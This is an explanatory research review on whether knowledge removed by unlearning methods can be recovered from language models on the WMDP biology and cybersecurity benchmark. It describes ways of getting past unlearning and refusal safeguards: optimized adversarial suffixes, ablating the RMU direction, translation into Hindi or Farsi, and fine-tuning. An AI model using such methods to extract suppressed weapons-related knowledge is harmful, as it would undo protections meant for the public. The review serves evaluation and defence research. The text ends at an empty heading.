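# Testing whether unlearned knowledge can be recovered from a language model without changing its weights

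## What unlearning does to a model, and why tests with fixed weights are informative

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses some chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. Interest in it grew out of privacy law, because people with a right to have their data deleted may also want its traces removed from any model that learned from it. Since about 2024, researchers have also applied it to hazardous knowledge in large language models, meaning knowledge that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer systems.

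A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually keep users from getting hazardous knowledge by training the model to refuse certain requests, but users regularly get around this with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to avoid a refusal. Developers can also filter hazardous text out of the training data, but an existing model would then have to be retrained from scratch, which few can afford. Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge from an existing model with a short round of further training. If it succeeds, a jailbreak can't retrieve the knowledge because the model no longer has it.

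A model that has lost a fact and a model that still holds it but can no longer output it may well give the same wrong answer to the same question, so a wrong answer alone may not show whether the fact is gone.

### The benchmark and the training texts

Much of the evidence rests on a single set of questions. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. (The Center for AI Safety's page on *The WMDP Benchmark* gives 4,157 questions; that was the first release, and both counts still circulate.)

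The questions are a proxy because their writers left out the most dangerous facts and asked instead about the precursors, neighbours and components of those facts. To test this proxy, Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. They caution that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows, though a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse.

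A second benchmark, MMLU, helps detect whether a method has removed knowledge simply by wrecking the model. It is a multiple-choice test over 57 subjects, and a good unlearning method should leave the model's score about the same.

Unlearning also needs a forget set, which holds the content the model should lose, and a retain set, which holds text on which it should stay the same. For biology, Li and colleagues built the forget set from the research papers behind the WMDP questions. For cybersecurity, they used passages from the code-hosting site GitHub. They did not train on the WMDP questions, because the aim is to unlearn a field rather than a list of answers. The retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They had also prepared retain sets of ordinary biology and computing text, but training on text so close to the forget set tended to restore the unwanted knowledge.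 *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses this standard set-up, with the same WMDP texts and Wikitext, and compares its new method with the one Li and colleagues proposed.

### How RMU works

That method is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which acts on vectors inside the model that users never see. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a running vector for each token through a stack of layers. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer is an activation. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it, so later layers depend entirely on what earlier ones have left in the stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into probabilities for the next token.

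RMU exploits this dependence, in the following steps.

1. Choose a layer ℓ. Li and colleagues went for a fairly early one: layer 7 in Zephyr-7B and in Mixtral-8x7B, layer 15 in the larger Yi-34B.
2. Draw a random vector u of length one, and keep it for the whole of training.
3. On forget-set text, penalize the distance between the activation h(x) at that layer and a scaled copy of u. The forget loss, averaged over tokens, is ‖h(x) − c·u‖², where the number c sets how large the target is.
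4. On retain-set text, penalize any drift from the original model's activation h₀(x). The retain loss, averaged in the same way, is ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖².
5. Minimize the sum, forget loss + α · retain loss. The weight α is large (1,200 for Zephyr-7B), and training touches only layer ℓ and the two layers before it.

These losses don't refer to any particular fact. Training drives the activation on every hazardous text towards the same large, meaningless vector, so the layers above ℓ, whose weights don't change, receive an input unlike anything they learned to process. Li and colleagues chose a random direction for this vector after first trying a method called CUT, which pushed activations towards a direction meant to represent a novice. They found that the effect depended on the size of the push and hardly at all on its direction.

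Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, compared Zephyr-7B's activations before and after RMU. On hazardous prompts, the two models' activations diverge sharply at the layer where RMU applies its loss, and the unlearned model's activation vector becomes much longer. The unlearned model then writes incoherent text, with stray words and long runs of line breaks. They summarize RMU as flooding the residual stream with "junk" in hazardous contexts and otherwise doing roughly nothing.

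A model in this state still produces a score, since WMDP scoring only looks at which of the four answer letters gets the highest probability. Li and colleagues report these accuracies, in per cent, before and after RMU:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
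| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

They did not unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability. Overall MMLU losses were small, but scores in some subjects dropped sharply. Zephyr-7B fell from 52.4% to 25.9% on the virology questions, many of which cover ordinary textbook material.

### Other ways to unlearn

The oldest approach for language models is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the forget-set text less probable. Used alone, it soon ruins the model. Gradient difference therefore adds ordinary training on the retain set, minimizing a coefficient times the retain loss, minus the forget loss.

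Negative preference optimization (NPO) comes from preference training, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. NPO uses only the worse answers, which here are the forget-set answers, and trains the model to make them less likely. The updates shrink once an answer is much less likely than under the original model, so the model collapses more slowly than with gradient ascent. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) applied NPO with an added retain loss to Zephyr-7B. Biology accuracy fell from 64.4% to 29.5%, about as far as with RMU, but MMLU accuracy fell six points, compared with one point for RMU.

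Erasure of language memory (ELM) trains a model to write like someone who doesn't know about a concept. The training target is the original model's predictions, shifted towards those it makes when the context suggests a writer with no expertise. Another training term keeps the text fluent, so an ELM model should answer a hazardous prompt with readable but uninformative text instead of gibberish.

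Some methods called unlearning don't change the model's weights. *ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026), for example, derives refusal rules from a forget set and applies them as a filter or in the system prompt. Such a system needs no test of whether the knowledge is still in the weights, because they haven't changed.

### Suppression and removal

A model may score near 25% on WMDP because unlearning suppressed the knowledge or because it removed it. Suppressed knowledge is still in the weights but does not affect the model's answers to ordinary questions. After removal, the weights no longer hold the knowledge, so no input or change to the activations can bring it out.

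*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal precisely. Consider whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Had the true answer been the other year, the original model's training data would have been different, and so would its weights. Unlearning has removed the fact if this difference is gone, so that the unlearned weights would look the same whichever year was correct, apart from chance variation in training. Formally, let Y be the answer, θ the weights after the original training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Removal means I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Even someone with unlimited skill who studied the unlearned weights could then do no better than guess. The definition only suits facts that nobody could work out from other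 facts, which is why the example is a choice between two adjacent years.

An older standard requires the model to be indistinguishable from one trained from the start without the forget set. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, call this "true forgetting" and define two weaker grades: behavioural suppression, where only the output changes, and representation-level attenuation, where the internal traces also weaken. None of the method families in their survey achieves true forgetting. Li and colleagues wrote that, because their training altered only three layers, RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

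After unlearning, a model can have lost some facts while still retaining others that it no longer gives in its answers. An average score over a thousand questions won't distinguish between the two.

### The argument from fixed weights

Suppose that unlearning takes a model from 64% to 30% on the biology questions, and that the same model then scores 55% after a tester changes the prompt or adjusts the activations as it runs. The case for suppression goes like this:

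1. The weights were the same in both runs.
2. The test did not supply the answers.
3. The higher score reflects knowledge of the subject.
4. Therefore the knowledge was in the weights all along, and unlearning had left it there.

Łucki and colleagues use this reasoning when they observe that methods which leave the weights unchanged can only reach knowledge the weights still contain. The inference is hard to fault, because whatever the model draws on must come from either its weights or the tester. But a particular experiment may not satisfy the premises, and the premise most open to doubt differs from test to test.

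A test that only alters the prompt plainly leaves the weights unchanged. This is less clear-cut for directional ablation, which subtracts from each activation its component along one chosen direction. Arditi and Chughtai point out that a tester can get the same effect by editing the weights. How much information the intervention could carry therefore matters more than whether the weights file changed. One direction per layer, averaged over many prompts and subtracted in the same way on every question, could carry very little information about the answers to 1,273 separate questions.

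Added context most obviously threatens the premise that the test supplied no answers. A passage on the right topic may contain the answer or something close to it, and a model that never held the fact can read it there. Worked examples pose a milder risk. Computer-optimized prompts also draw on correct answers during the search, but Łucki and colleagues used only six WMDP questions for this, so any direct leak is small relative to the whole test. Activation steering adds a chosen vector to the activations. If the tester computed that vector from the original model, or from text about the hazardous subject, it could bring in content along with any general effect. Probes, small classifiers that read information from activations, carry a similar risk because they are trained on questions with the answers attached. The logit lens is safer in this respect because it uses the model's own output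 matrix to read a prediction off an intermediate layer, which requires no training.

When a test rewords or translates questions, the main doubt is whether the score still measures knowledge. A new phrasing can raise the score without the model using any hazardous fact, by making the wrong options easier to rule out or by suiting the model's guessing habits. Deeb and Roger found that some WMDP questions test skill and that several can depend on the same piece of information, and they filtered the set before using it. A ten-point rise may therefore reflect fewer separate facts than it seems to. Its interpretation also depends heavily on which baseline the tester uses and how the answers are scored.

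### Why fine-tuning is weaker evidence on this point

The best-known way to undo unlearning is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small amount of text. Li and colleagues applied RMU to Mistral-7B, the model from which Zephyr-7B descends, then fine-tuned it on the cybersecurity forget set, which restored its WMDP score. The general result was familiar by 2026, when *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* stated that current unlearning fails after a few steps of adversarial fine-tuning.

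Recovering the knowledge by training on the forget set may be enough evidence for someone deciding whether to release a model, but it doesn't show that the knowledge was still there, because the model may have relearned it from the forget set. Fast recovery is some evidence that the knowledge remained, since a model is unlikely to learn a field from scratch with only a handful of examples. But as Deeb and Roger note, relearning time is informative only when compared with how long a model that never saw the material takes to learn it, and few people can afford to train such a model.

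There are two good ways to test whether fine-tuning recovers knowledge rather than teaching it again. Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned on text outside the hazardous domain. After training on ten examples from the retain set, the RMU version of Zephyr-7B scored 61.6% on biology, compared with 64.4% for the original model. Deeb and Roger split a set of facts into two parts that reveal nothing about each other, trained the unlearned model on one part and tested it on the other. For every unlearning method they tried, at settings that kept general ability nearly intact, the unlearned model reached at least 88% of the accuracy of an original model given the same training.

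These fine-tuning experiments are strong, arguably stronger than a jailbreak that gains a few points, but each still needs an argument that the fine-tuning data could not have taught the model the answers. A test with fixed weights doesn't need that argument because it does not train the model, though the tester must still account for what they put into the prompt or the activations.

### What a failed recovery is worth

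One sound recovery is enough to show that the knowledge was present, but a failed attempt means only that this test did not recover it.

Tests of RMU show how little a failed attack can establish. Li and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer of their unlearned models, and the probes scored barely above chance. They also ran GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of tokens to append to a prompt until the model complies, on one biology and one cybersecurity prompt. The original Yi-34B complied in under 50 steps, while the unlearned version was still producing gibberish after 2,500. They took this as a sign that the unlearning was robust to attack. Łucki and colleagues then redesigned the search around what RMU does to the residual stream, which makes theirs an adaptive test, and raised the biology score of the RMU version of Zephyr-7B from 29.9% to 53.9%. The two teams attacked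 different models, so the comparison is not exact.

Deeb and Roger give a general reason why tests with fixed weights can miss knowledge that a model still has. Nobody can try every jailbreak, and some will work where others fail. A probe reads only the activations the model computes on a given input, and knowledge can be stored in the weights without appearing in those activations.

The same caution applies when a test recovers only part of the lost knowledge. When Arditi and Chughtai removed the direction that RMU adds, the model regained about 71% of its lost biology score, and they took the remaining gap as a sign of deeper unlearning. Łucki and colleagues later recovered the full loss by using a separate direction for each layer.

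A failure to recover knowledge can still be some evidence that the knowledge is gone, if the tester first shows that the test works on a model known to retain hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger built such a model by teaching it random birthdays through training only the lower half of its layers, then running the unlearning only on the upper half, so what the lower layers had learned was still there. They made it to stress-test their own fine-tuning method, but it would work equally well for tests that leave the weights unchanged. If a method failed to recover the birthdays, its failure on a model that scores 25% on WMDP would be little evidence that the knowledge is gone.

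### Who can run which test

Whether suppression is good enough depends on who has access to the model. An API lets people query a model that runs on a company's own servers. They can reword or translate their questions, add context and try jailbreaks. Some APIs also show token probabilities or offer fine-tuning. Someone who holds the weights can do all of this and also read and change activations, compute gradients and retrain the model.

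Optimized prompts fall between the two. Shankar and colleagues count the automated search for them among the attacks possible with query access, whereas Łucki and colleagues treat it as an attack that needs the weights. The standard search needs the weights because it uses gradients, but once a string has been found, anyone who can prompt the same model can use it without them.

The RMU paper describes a plan for models served through an API. The company keeps the weights and applies unlearning last, after any fine-tuning a customer has ordered and just before the model goes into service. One of RMU's developers repeated this point in a comment under Arditi and Chughtai's post, saying that the paper had concentrated on attackers who fine-tune through an API and so had examined only probing and GCG. The developer also welcomed the wider tests and wondered whether RMU should still count as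 an unlearning method, or whether "circuit breaking", a name for methods that interrupt harmful output as it forms, might fit better. A later comment added that the paper had itself reported recovery by fine-tuning.

This is a fair defence of the design, but it does not support the same paper's stronger claim that unlearned models lack the knowledge even when jailbroken. That claim is about what the weights contain, not who can access them. The defence also does not apply to models with open weights, as Li and colleagues acknowledge when discussing relearning.

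*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering pretraining data, notes that frontier models are often served through APIs, which is the case RMU was built for. But no developer appears to have reported in 2025 or 2026 that it serves a model that has undergone this kind of unlearning. The closest public statement is from Anthropic, which ITPro quotes as saying that it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" Claude Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities during training. That description fits data filtering and unlearning equally well. In separate research, Anthropic trained a model to store virology, cybersecurity and two other domains in separate modules, and deleting a module worked about as well as never having trained on its data. This method has to be used during training, so it can't be applied to an existing model.

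## Setting baselines and scoring the answers

Recovery is measured as a rise in score, so its size depends on the baseline score and on how answers are scored. Either choice can change the measured recovery by more than many of the tests raise the score.

### The scores to take first

Before trying to recover any knowledge, a tester needs the accuracy of the original model, the unlearned model and random guessing on both WMDP and MMLU. Questions in both benchmarks have four options, so guessing scores about 25%. A broken model that always picks the same letter may score slightly above or below 25%, depending on how often that letter is correct.

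A tester needs WMDP scores to measure how much knowledge there is to recover, and MMLU scores to check that the model still works. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B and scored three MMLU subjects close to WMDP (virology, college biology and computer security) separately from the rest. With RMU, the model lost 48% of its original WMDP accuracy and 28% of its accuracy on the neighbouring subjects. With gradient ascent, it lost 55% and 57% respectively, and its accuracy on the rest of MMLU also fell heavily. On WMDP alone, both methods look successful. When the researchers retrained the models to bring the knowledge back, the RMU model regained 27 points and the gradient-ascent model hardly any. The gradient-ascent model had collapsed, but without the MMLU scores a reader might conclude that the method had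 removed the knowledge.

Jang, Hossain and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025). Four of the methods that resisted their reworded prompts had also lowered the model's score on a shortened MMLU, and they suspected that some of the apparent robustness was general damage to the model. Tests that change activations need another MMLU score, taken while the change is in place, because the change can also damage the model.

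The baseline and the test should also use the same prompt format. Chat models expect a chat template, a fixed markup around each message, but some testers leave it out. Łucki and colleagues trained an early version of a refusal model that scored 28.7% on WMDP biology with the template and 46.8% without it. A tester who used the template only for the baseline would have credited the test with an 18-point gain that came from dropping the template. The difference is smaller for the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, which scored 31.7% with the template and 29.9% without it.

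### What each scoring rule counts as knowledge

Testers mark answers in four main ways.

| Scoring rule | What counts as knowing | Refusal or gibberish | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable letter | The right letter is the most probable of A, B, C and D | Ignored, since the four letters still have probabilities | 25% |
| Written answer | The model writes the right letter | Wrong, or credited at 25%, depending on the tester | 25% if the model always answers |
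| Graded free text | The model gives the right answer without seeing the options | No credit | Near zero |
| Best of k samples | At least one of k answers is right | No credit, but another sample may be right | Rises with k |

The usual scoring rule for WMDP takes the most probable of the four answer letters as the model's answer. This can detect knowledge behind a refusal, because a model that would write "I can't help with that" still gives each letter some probability. The rule is also lenient, because a slight preference for the correct letter scores the same as certainty.

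Even so, unlearning can distort this score. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Zephyr-7B unlearned with NPO, which scored 26% on WMDP biology. When they added a fifth option, in which the model says it doesn't know, the model chose it over 90% of the time. The 26% therefore came from ranking four letters the model would nearly always have avoided. A score well below 25% would also be suspicious, because a model needs some knowledge of the right answers to avoid them consistently.

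Scoring the written answer is closer to what a user sees, but the tester must decide how to score a response that doesn't give a letter. Jang and colleagues credited every such case with 25%, the value of a guess. This mattered most for RMU, where only 40% of the answers were in a valid format. Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, evidently counted non-answers as wrong, since some of their unlearned models score far below 25%. They also report accuracy on just the questions the model answered. Dividing the overall accuracy by that figure gives the share of questions answered, which can then be used to calculate the score under the 25% rule. The table does this for WMDP biology, with the questions in English and then in Hindi. LLMU combines gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model on retain-set text.

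| Model and prompt | Questions answered | Score if non-answers are wrong | Score if non-answers earn 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B with RMU, English | 37% | 14.6% | 30.3% |
| Zephyr-7B with RMU, Hindi | 91% | 29.3% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-8B with LLMU, English | 5% | 3.0% | 26.7% |
| Llama-3-8B with LLMU, Hindi | 77% | 37.4% | 43.2% |

For the RMU model, translation doubles the score under the strict rule but adds only about one point under the lenient one, so nearly all of the apparent recovery came from the model answering more often. For the LLMU model, translation still adds about 16 points under the lenient rule, so it did more than fix the format. The strict rule also affected the choice of training settings, because Doshi and Cooper Stickland looked for settings that brought the unlearned score below 20%. (The exception was the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, which they took ready-made.)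 Under the strict rule, a model usually scores that low by failing to answer, which a new prompt may easily fix.

Accuracy on the answered questions alone can be misleading. The LLMU model got 59.4% of its English answers right, but it answered only about 64 questions, and those may have been unusually easy or harmless.

Grading free text removes the answer options, so the model has to produce the answer instead of recognizing it. Reisizadeh and colleagues had a second language model compare each response with the correct answer and grade it from 1 to 3. A response gets the top grade if it explicitly supports the correct answer, and the middle grade if it contains relevant knowledge but doesn't explicitly support that answer. They adopted this method because a model can choose the wrong letter and still reveal something hazardous in its explanation. But a response containing only ordinary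 textbook biology may also get the middle grade. Their NPO model leaked nothing by this measure because it wrote gibberish, which they attributed to over-forgetting.

A low free-text score can mean that the model lacks the knowledge or just that it can no longer write properly. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that an optimized prefix brought accuracy almost back to its original level when they scored answers by letter probability, but added little when they scored the generated text. The text score is probably more relevant to the risk of misuse, while the letter score is a more sensitive test of whether the weights still hold the knowledge.

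### Sampling many answers

Most evaluations use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token and so gives the same answer each time. Deployed models usually sample instead, choosing each token at random in proportion to its probability, so they may occasionally give an answer that greedy decoding never produces. Code benchmarks account for this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Reisizadeh and colleagues define a similar measure for unlearning called leak@k, which is the expected highest score among k sampled answers.

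To estimate it, they generate n = 200 answers per question. If each answer is either right or wrong and c of them are right, the estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If only 4 of the 200 answers are right, the estimate is 2% for k = 1 and 98% for k = 128.

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) lists plain sampling among its recovery methods and treats its success as a sign that the knowledge is still in the weights. That inference requires a comparison with a baseline that lacks the knowledge, using the same number of samples. On four-option questions, a model that picked letters at random would be right at least once in eight tries on about 90% of them. Lucky guesses are less likely in free text, but Reisizadeh and colleagues' results on TOFU show that they still happen. TOFU is a benchmark of facts about invented authors, so researchers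 can train a control model that never saw the forget set. The control gave at least one correct answer 16.9% of the time with one sample and 62.2% with 128. The model unlearned with NPO went from 20.6% to 74.5%. At 128 samples, only the 12 points above the control may be evidence that the NPO model retained knowledge. Reisizadeh and colleagues' WMDP experiments have no such control.

Leak@k is also open to a practical objection, because the scorer uses the answer key to pick the best of the 128 answers, while a user who doesn't know the answer has to work out which one to believe. The measure is reasonable where a single disclosure does the harm, as with a private address, but less convincing for technical knowledge that somebody has to act on.

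### The design of the Łucki experiments

Later sections draw repeatedly on experiments in which Łucki and colleagues compared four versions of Zephyr-7B: the original model, the public RMU version, and two they trained themselves. They trained one with NPO and the other with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way of training a model to refuse.

A GPT-4 model wrote about 10,000 multiple-choice training questions from each of the WMDP text collections. For hazardous questions, DPO used one of 80 stock refusals as the preferred answer and the correct option as the rejected answer. For harmless questions, it preferred the correct option and rejected the refusal. NPO used only the rejected answers to the hazardous questions. Both methods also trained on ordinary chat data to protect general ability.

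They scored every model by the most probable letter, so that a refusal would not hide what the model knew. The baselines, in per cent and without the chat template, were:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4 | 42.6 | 58.1 |
| RMU | 29.9 | 27.7 | 57.1 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 32.7 | 52.1 (biology), 55.2 (cyber) |
| DPO | 27.9 | 33.5 | 49.7 (biology), 55.0 (cyber) |

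RMU is a single model, but NPO and DPO each needed one model for biology and another for cybersecurity, hence the two MMLU scores.

The DPO model is a useful baseline because hardly anyone believes that teaching a model to refuse removes what it knows. Yet it has the lowest biology score of the four models, so a low score under ordinary questioning can't distinguish unlearning from refusal training. If unlearning removes more knowledge than refusal training does, the tests should recover less from the unlearned models than from the DPO model, but several tests recovered more from the RMU model.

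One weakness of the comparison is that this DPO model learned to reject the correct options to multiple-choice questions written from the WMDP texts, in much the same format as the benchmark. That training lowers the probabilities of the answer letters used in scoring, and it reduced the biology model's MMLU score by more than eight points. An ordinary chat model with general refusal training would probably score much higher on WMDP under the same scoring rule.

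### Gap recovered

To compare tests across models and subjects, divide the rise in score by the amount that unlearning took away:

gap recovered = (tested − unlearned) / (original − unlearned)

The result is 0% if the test didn't change the score and 100% if it restored the original score. It can be negative, or exceed 100% if the tested model scores higher than the original.

For the RMU model in the table, unlearning lowered the biology score by 64.4 − 29.9 = 34.5 points and the cybersecurity score by 42.6 − 27.7 = 14.9 points. A test that adds 5 points therefore recovers about 14% of the biology gap (5/34.5) and about 34% of the cybersecurity gap (5/14.9). For the NPO model, 5 points would be about half of the 9.9-point cybersecurity gap. Łucki and colleagues put their biology results first because the narrow cybersecurity gap makes the cybersecurity scores more volatile.

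Recovering a large percentage of a small gap may mean recovering very little knowledge, so a tester should also report the number of points recovered. The percentage also depends on how non-answers are scored. In Doshi and Cooper Stickland's figures for the RMU model, the Hindi translation recovers 28% of the gap if non-answers count as wrong and about 3% if each receives 25% credit.

Other papers use different denominators, so their percentages aren't interchangeable with this one. Ataee and Triantafillou divide the drop by the original score, including the part expected from guessing. By their formula, a model that fell from 64.4% to chance, 25%, would have dropped by only 61%. Jang and colleagues subtract the 25% first, so that chance becomes zero.

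### Sampling error and the best of many prompts

The WMDP questions are a sample of the questions someone could have written on the subject, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. The standard error of an accuracy p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is about 1.3 percentage points at 30% accuracy on the 1,273 biology questions, and about 1.0 point at 28% on the 1,987 cybersecurity questions. Although the cybersecurity error is smaller, it is nearly 7% of the cybersecurity gap, while the biology error is under 4% of the biology gap, because the cybersecurity gap is much narrower.

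By this measure, the RMU model's 29.9% on biology is about four standard errors above chance, so unlearning didn't quite bring the model down to guessing. The same standard error makes a rise of one or two points weak evidence of recovery. When both scores come from the same questions, a tester can judge the change more precisely by counting how many answers went from wrong to right and how many went from right to wrong.

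The standard error applies to a single test chosen in advance. Many studies try several prompts and report the one that worked best, which biases the result upwards even if none of them has any effect. Suppose a tester tries 20 variants with no real effect, and their scores vary independently around 30% with a standard error of 1.28 points. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best variant will appear to gain about 2.4 points on average, or 7% of the biology gap.

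In practice the bias is smaller, because the variants usually share the same questions and their scores rise and fall together. If every pair of scores has correlation r, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − r). It is about 1.7 points when r is 0.5, and zero when the variants don't change any answers.

Doshi and Cooper Stickland report the maximum score over a set of translations, rephrasings and prompts with worked examples. Across their 12 combinations of unlearned model and benchmark, 11 different prompts scored highest, including translations into Telugu and Farsi and worked examples from jurisprudence. With so many different winners, luck probably helped determine which prompt won, although it can't explain a gain as large as the LLMU model's. The same bias arises when a tester reads predictions from every layer and reports the best one, as Łucki and colleagues do for the logit lens.

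A tester can fix this by choosing the best variant on half of the questions and reporting its score on the other half. The standard error rises only from 1.3 points to about 1.8.

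## Rewording, reformatting and translating the question

Unlearning trains a model on particular texts, but nobody controls exactly which features of those texts the model learns to respond to. The WMDP forget sets are research papers and computer code, mostly in English and full of technical terms. After training on them, a model may fail a question because of its subject, vocabulary, layout or language. A tester can reword, reformat or translate the question without changing its meaning. If the model can then answer a question in Hindi or plain words that it couldn't answer in technical English, the knowledge is still in the weights and unlearning has blocked only some of the ways to reach it.

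*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) calls this weakness "form-dependent bias". Its benchmark uses 200 well-known people as unlearning targets and tests knowledge of them in four formats.

### Early tests on Harry Potter and invented authors

In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to forget the Harry Potter books, using text in which generic content replaced names and other telling details. They measured the result with a Familiarity score, based on GPT-4's judgments of how well a model continues passages about the books. The unlearned model scored 77% below the original.

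In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the original and unlearned models on prompts that GPT-4 had translated into Spanish and Russian. Familiarity dropped sharply for both models, and the unlearned model stayed below the original. The researchers took this as a sign that the unlearning carried over to other languages, but the original model scored so low on the translated prompts that there was little room for a difference to appear.

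Changing the format had a much larger effect. A model scores well on Familiarity by writing text full of Harry Potter terms, which the unlearning had trained this model to avoid. When Lynch and colleagues asked trivia questions instead, the unlearned model did slightly better than the original on short answers, and the gap between the two models on two-choice questions was far smaller than one would expect from the Familiarity scores. The unlearning had mostly removed the model's tendency to write this kind of text.

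In *Towards Robust Evaluation of Unlearning in LLMs via Data Transformations*, Joshi, Saha and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of format more systematically. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the TOFU facts about 200 invented authors, written as questions and answers, then used gradient difference to unlearn some of those facts in the same format. They then tested the unlearned facts in five other formats: multiple choice, filling a gap at the end of a sentence, completing an analogy, picking the odd one out, and reading comprehension. Because the authors are invented, the model's scores before fine-tuning are a baseline for not knowing the facts, and perfect unlearning would return the score in every format to that baseline. The amount of forgetting varied widely between formats.

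Those drops aren't directly comparable because the formats use different metrics. The comprehension format also puts all the facts in the prompt, so a good score shows that the model can find answers in the prompt but is weak evidence that its weights still store those facts.

*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for individual scientific claims. Models made many errors on the questions used in unlearning but far fewer when those questions were rephrased. Unlearning lowered accuracy most on true/false and assertion-and-reason questions, and less on multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank ones. Someone who tested only with true/false questions would therefore overestimate how much the model had forgotten.

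### Recovered knowledge and willingness to answer

Doshi and Cooper Stickland applied these tests to WMDP. They used RMU and LLMU, the gradient-ascent method, separately on each of two models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. Besides the two WMDP subjects, they used a biology forget set they compiled from Wikipedia, and measured how well the models had forgotten it with the biology-related subjects of MMLU.

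The researchers suspected that the unlearned models were reacting to technical vocabulary, so many of their 25 rewordings disguise it. Some replace jargon with everyday words, or with letters defined before the question. Others turn the question into a poem or a conversation, put irrelevant text before it, or translate it into one of 11 languages. The researchers also tried worked examples, which are a form of added context.

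Across the 12 combinations of model, method and subject, a translation gave the highest score in five, worked examples in five and plain words in one. In the remaining one, nothing beat the ordinary question. The published accuracy gains exceed 1,000% in two cases, but these are relative to scores of 1% and 3%, which are so low only because non-answers count as wrong.

For each case where a rewording won, the table shows the share of questions answered (the published score divided by accuracy on the answered questions) and the score with non-answers credited at 25%. All figures are percentages, given before and after the rewording.

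| Model, method, subject and rewording | Published score | Share answered | Accuracy when answered | Score with 25% credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, LLMU, WMDP biology, Hindi | 3.0 → 37.4 | 5 → 77 | 59.4 → 48.6 | 26.7 → 43.2 |
| Llama-3, LLMU, WMDP cybersecurity, Farsi | 1.0 → 17.8 | 2 → 38 | 51.4 → 46.8 | 25.5 → 33.3 |
| Zephyr, LLMU, WMDP biology, Bengali | 18.5 → 25.4 | 27 → 76 | 68.9 → 33.3 | 36.8 → 31.3 |
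| Zephyr, RMU, WMDP biology, Hindi | 14.6 → 29.3 | 37 → 91 | 39.1 → 32.1 | 30.3 → 31.5 |
| Zephyr, RMU, Wikipedia biology, Telugu | 9.7 → 29.8 | 25 → 96 | 38.6 → 31.2 | 28.4 → 30.9 |
| Llama-3, RMU, WMDP cybersecurity, plain words | 6.0 → 16.4 | 18 → 60 | 33.6 → 27.4 | 26.5 → 26.4 |

The first row shows the paper's most striking result. Translating the questions into Hindi added 34.4 points to the score, even though accuracy on the answered questions fell, so the whole rise came from the model answering more often. Guessing on the extra questions would have earned 18 of those points, so the other 16 required some knowledge of biology. The model answered about 980 questions in Hindi and got about 476 right, compared with about 245 expected from guessing. This version of Llama-3 had therefore kept a good deal of the knowledge that LLMU was supposed to remove.

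The Farsi result follows the same pattern on a smaller scale, but the Bengali result reverses when non-answers receive credit. Translation into Bengali raised the score by 37% under the published rule and lowered it by more than five points with that credit. In English, this model had answered about a quarter of the questions and got most of those right. In Bengali, it answered three times as many, with accuracy not far above guessing.

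For RMU, almost none of the apparent recovery remains once non-answers are given credit. Rewording the questions in plain language nearly tripled the Llama-3 model's published cybersecurity score but did not change its adjusted score. Doshi and Cooper Stickland correctly concluded from a significance test that the models' answers are not random, since 32.1% on some 1,160 Hindi questions is about five standard errors above chance. But the RMU model already scored above chance in English, and translation barely improved its score.

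They conclude that unlearning teaches a model a filter, which simple prompts can bypass. Their prompting results support this for LLMU on Llama-3. For RMU, the better support comes from a separate experiment in which they fine-tuned the unlearned models on general web text. The RMU version of Zephyr rose back to 65.7% on WMDP biology, against 66.3% for the original. Unless the web text taught it the subject, the model had kept the knowledge, and all 25 rewordings had failed to recover most of it.

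### Irrelevant text before the question

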